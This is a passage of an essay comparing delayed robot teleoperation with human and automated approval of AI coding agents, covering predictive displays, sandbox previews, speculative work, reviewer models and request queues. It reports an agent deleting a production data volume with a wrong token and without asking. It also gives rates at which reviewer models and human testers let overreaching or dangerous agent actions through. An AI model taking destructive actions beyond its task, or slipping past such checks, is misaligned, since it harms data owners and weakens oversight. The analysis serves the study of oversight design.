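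The best place for an approval was directly before the deletion. The agent sent its command with `curl`, a general tool for web requests. Requiring approval only for commands that delete files would therefore not have stopped it, but requiring approval for network access would have. The person reviewing the request would then have seen "volumeDelete" and an identification code, which doesn't show whether the data belongs to production or staging. Someone who knew that the task involved no deletions would have had good reason to refuse, but someone answering their fiftieth request of the day might not have noticed the deletion.

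Railway was in a better position to prevent the damage than anyone at PocketOS. It already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its website, but it carried out commands sent by programs immediately. Railway has since added the same delay for programs. An agent can still send the deletion command with the wrong token and without asking anyone, but the customer now has two days to undo it, so an ordinary review at the end of the run can catch the mistake in time.

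## Can the wait be shortened or put to use?

Engineers can't make a radio signal travel faster, so they have looked for ways to let the operator of a delayed robot arm wait less often or do something useful while waiting. Both approaches have counterparts for AI agents. A person can also shorten an agent's wait by letting software answer some of its approval requests.

### Showing the expected result at once

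A *predictive display* shows the operator where the arm will be before the delayed picture arrives. As Sheridan (1984) describes it in *Review of Teleoperator Research*, the operator's commands go both to the distant arm and to a computer model of it, which the computer draws as a line figure on top of the delayed video. When she moves the joystick, the line figure moves immediately, and the arm in the video follows one round trip later. She can line the figure up with a target and correct it without waiting after each attempt.

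Sheridan reports that this reduced completion times by "50-150 percent" at delays of 1 to 3 seconds. Times can't fall by more than 100%, so he may have meant that people worked 50 to 150% faster, which would cut their times by about 33 to 60%.

In *The phantom robot*, Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1990) replaced the line figure with a realistic image of the arm. The realistic image helped significantly while the arm was moving freely in a simple tapping task with a long delay. They concluded that three-dimensional tasks would probably need two views or a stereoscopic picture. A flat image hides depth, which is also why Black's students sometimes lowered the peg in front of the hole.

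*Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* classifies predictive displays as open-loop compensation, since real feedback arrives no sooner. The model uses the commands and the shape of the arm, so the operator still has to wait for the video to see whether the block has slipped out of the gripper. According to *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026), some newer displays use neural networks to generate the future picture. That picture could include the block, but might show it in the gripper when it is really on the floor.

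Predictions can work well when little is likely to go wrong. In *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), 15 people each made five scans with a remote ultrasound probe. A preview image significantly shortened their completion times. With the preview, neither time nor effort differed significantly between no delay and a half-second delay, although a test with 15 people could easily fail to detect a small difference.

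### Working ahead in a simulation

*Teleprogramming* goes further by letting the operator continue the task in a simulation. In *Model Based Teleoperation to Eliminate Feedback Delay*, Paul, Funda and colleagues (1991) gave her a small robot arm as a controller. It pushed back on her hand when the simulated arm touched something. A computer turned her movements into short commands, such as moving to a surface and stopping on contact. The distant robot was to carry out these commands one by one after the delay.

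The commands contain no instructions for handling errors, so if the robot gets stuck, it stops and reports back. The operator's display flashes and returns to the point where the robot stopped, and she tries something else from there. She waits only when something goes wrong, but she then loses whatever she did in the simulation after that point, which is at least 10 seconds of work with a 10-second delay.

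In a later report with the same title, Paul, Lindsay and colleagues (1993) describe an operator exploring the inside of a box while the robot followed about 3 seconds behind. The system could run for up to 30 minutes at a time. After an error, the operator could feel a replay of the robot's movements to help her work out what had happened.

The robot's sensors could detect that it was stuck, but not that it was exploring the wrong box. Similarly, an agent's own tests can miss that it has misunderstood its task.

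### Scaling movements to the delay

People tend to reach too far when the video is delayed. *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation* tests a correction that shrinks the robot's movements according to how much each person overshoots. If someone's hand reaches 12 mm with a delay and 10 mm without one, the system multiplies their movements by 10/12, about 0.83.

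Twenty people tried this at delays of 100, 250 and 400 milliseconds. In simulation, the correction improved key measures by up to 20 to 25%, most clearly at longer delays. On a real surgical robot, movements became smoother and straighter, but their end points were no more accurate overall and were less accurate at 250 milliseconds. The corrected trials always came after the uncorrected ones, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

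In the Sheridan–Ferrell equation, better aim reduces the number of moves but not the delay. The study didn't count waits, and its delays were much shorter than those to the Moon, so we can't use it to estimate the time that scaling would save there.

### Previewing a run in a copy

The closest thing to a predictive display for an agent is a trial run in an isolated copy of the project. Suppose an agent has to reformat 40,000 customer addresses. If it asks for permission before running anything, the developer sees only a command. Running the command on a copy of the database first lets her see that 312 addresses have lost their postcodes before she decides whether to allow it on the real one.

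The preview saves time by letting the agent do more between stops without risking the real data. It doesn't shorten any single wait, because she still has to answer.

*AOSpec* (2026), a system for speeding up agents, uses sandboxes that can isolate and reverse changes to files and running programs. It runs ahead only with actions whose effects the sandbox can contain. Anthropic points out that sandboxes take work to maintain, because developers must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. An agent that drafts an email in a sandbox also can't find out there how the customer will respond.

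The copy can also be out of date by the time a human approves the result. For example, customers may have changed their addresses since the agent copied the database. Software should check for such changes before applying the result.

### Carrying on while the request is pending

An agent can also ask for approval and keep working as if the answer will be yes. If the wait lasts as long as 30 actions and approval is 90% likely, this saves the time of 27 actions on average. If approval is denied, the agent discards the 30 actions and wastes the computing they used, but it finishes no later than if it had waited, as long as undoing the work is quick.

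The saving depends on how likely the person is to approve. The table uses Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, with the same 1% error rate and 30-action wait as before.

| What the agent is waiting for | Chance of approval | Action-times saved |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for one action | 97% | 29 |
| Review of a 42-action run | 66% | 20 |
| Approval of a plan | 61% | 18 |

These savings assume that the agent makes no new mistakes while it waits. At a 1% error rate, there is a 26% chance of at least one mistake in 30 further actions. If the wait lasted an hour, most of the extra work would come after the first mistake.

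The extra actions must also be reversible. An agent waiting for permission to email 3,000 customers can prepare next month's invoices, but it can't send anything on the assumption that the developer will agree.

While an agent waits for a human's answer, it should first do the work that doesn't depend on that answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compares suppliers without knowing how late a delivery can be. While it waits for the manager to reply, it can calculate each supplier's total cost, because those calculations will remain valid whatever she says.

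In their mathematical model, such work can make it better to ask sooner. An agent with nothing else to do may as well search old orders for the delivery limit before asking the manager. An agent with costs to calculate can ask at once and calculate while it waits. This wastes less of the agent's time but interrupts the manager more often. In one of their examples, her chance of having to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

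Other systems guess what comes next in more detail. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, used a fast model to predict an agent's next action and start on it early. The guesses were right up to 55% of the time, and starting early reduced the total time by up to 20%. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate with Memory*, also used idle time, including time spent waiting for a user's reply. Their system starts only work that has no side effects, and discards it if the guess was wrong. On customer-service tasks, it predicted the agent's exact next action 13% of the time, or 20% with a memory of earlier cases.

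A correct guess in Li and colleagues' system saves at most one model call and one action, which helps little during a five-minute wait. Guessing that a developer will approve a request is easier than guessing what a customer will type, and an agent that assumes approval can continue for many steps.

### Letting software answer

Automated review removes most of the waiting for permission. In the Codex example that Trębacz and colleagues describe, a second model reviewed 720 requests and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals, so only three requests reached a person. If each request took a person five minutes to answer, the waiting would fall from 60 hours to 15 minutes.

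The reviewing model also makes mistakes. In tests from March 2026, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, after which the agent usually only has to try again. It also allowed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Usually the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of artificial cases of this kind.

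People may stop far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode does. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. The testers refused only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed, so having them check its approvals as well would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A careful developer working on her own database might catch more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

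Automated permission doesn't replace a review of the work. The reviewing model doesn't check edits in the project folder, so misunderstandings such as the changed tax tests are as common as before.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at companies complete about 25% more pull requests. Those users chose auto mode, so some may have been more productive anyway.

### One person, several agents

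A developer who is waiting for one agent can answer another. This uses her time better, but an agent may now have to wait while she answers a different one.

*FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone control, estimates how many machines one person can serve by dividing the average time between a machine's requests by the time each request takes. In pilot studies, a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and replanning its route took 51 seconds. If every request were for a new route, one person could serve about five drones.

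That estimate assumes the pilot is never idle and requests never overlap. Suppose instead that each agent works for an average of 10 minutes before it needs an answer, and the developer takes an average of one minute to answer. Both times vary randomly, and the agent stops until she answers. A standard queueing calculation then gives these averages.

| Agents | Delay per request (minutes) | Answers per hour |
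|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 26 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 47 |
| 15 | 5.6 | 58 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 60 |

The simple formula would allow 10 agents, but with that many, the average delay almost triples. Going from 15 agents to 20 nearly doubles the delay and adds only two answers an hour.

In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), work that needs redoing returns to the queue and makes it longer. If a third of runs fail, each accepted run needs an average of 1.5 reviews, so 60 reviews an hour produce 40 accepted runs. The developer may also take longer over each review as she switches between more agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

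Remote operators of automated cars face the same problem. In an experiment on cars stopped at road works, *Introducing ROADS* (2025) found that the average request went unattended for longer as the number of requests increased.

Requests can also arrive all at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut in San Francisco that December. Its driverless cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars asked at the same time that a backlog delayed the answers. According to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 cars stalled, and Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can act more decisively. If a service that twenty coding agents rely on failed, their requests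 could overwhelm a developer in a similar way.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed set of controls for agents, compares the expected wait with how long somebody can still undo the action. If nobody can answer within that time, the software must treat the request as denied. Railway's two-day delay before deletions gives people much longer to respond, but a long enough queue could still take more than two days to clear.

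The order in which a person answers agents' questions also matters. In an example from Wang and colleagues, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the missing information itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only she can resolve, she should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave her free for the third task.

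Wang and colleagues tested a policy that takes the shared queue into account, using four purchasing agents and a scripted person. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and the penalty for searching was high, the policy reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and questions by an average of 11% compared with a policy that ignored the queue. The reduction varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. When the person was always available and the search penalty was just as high, the two policies had the same combined penalty.
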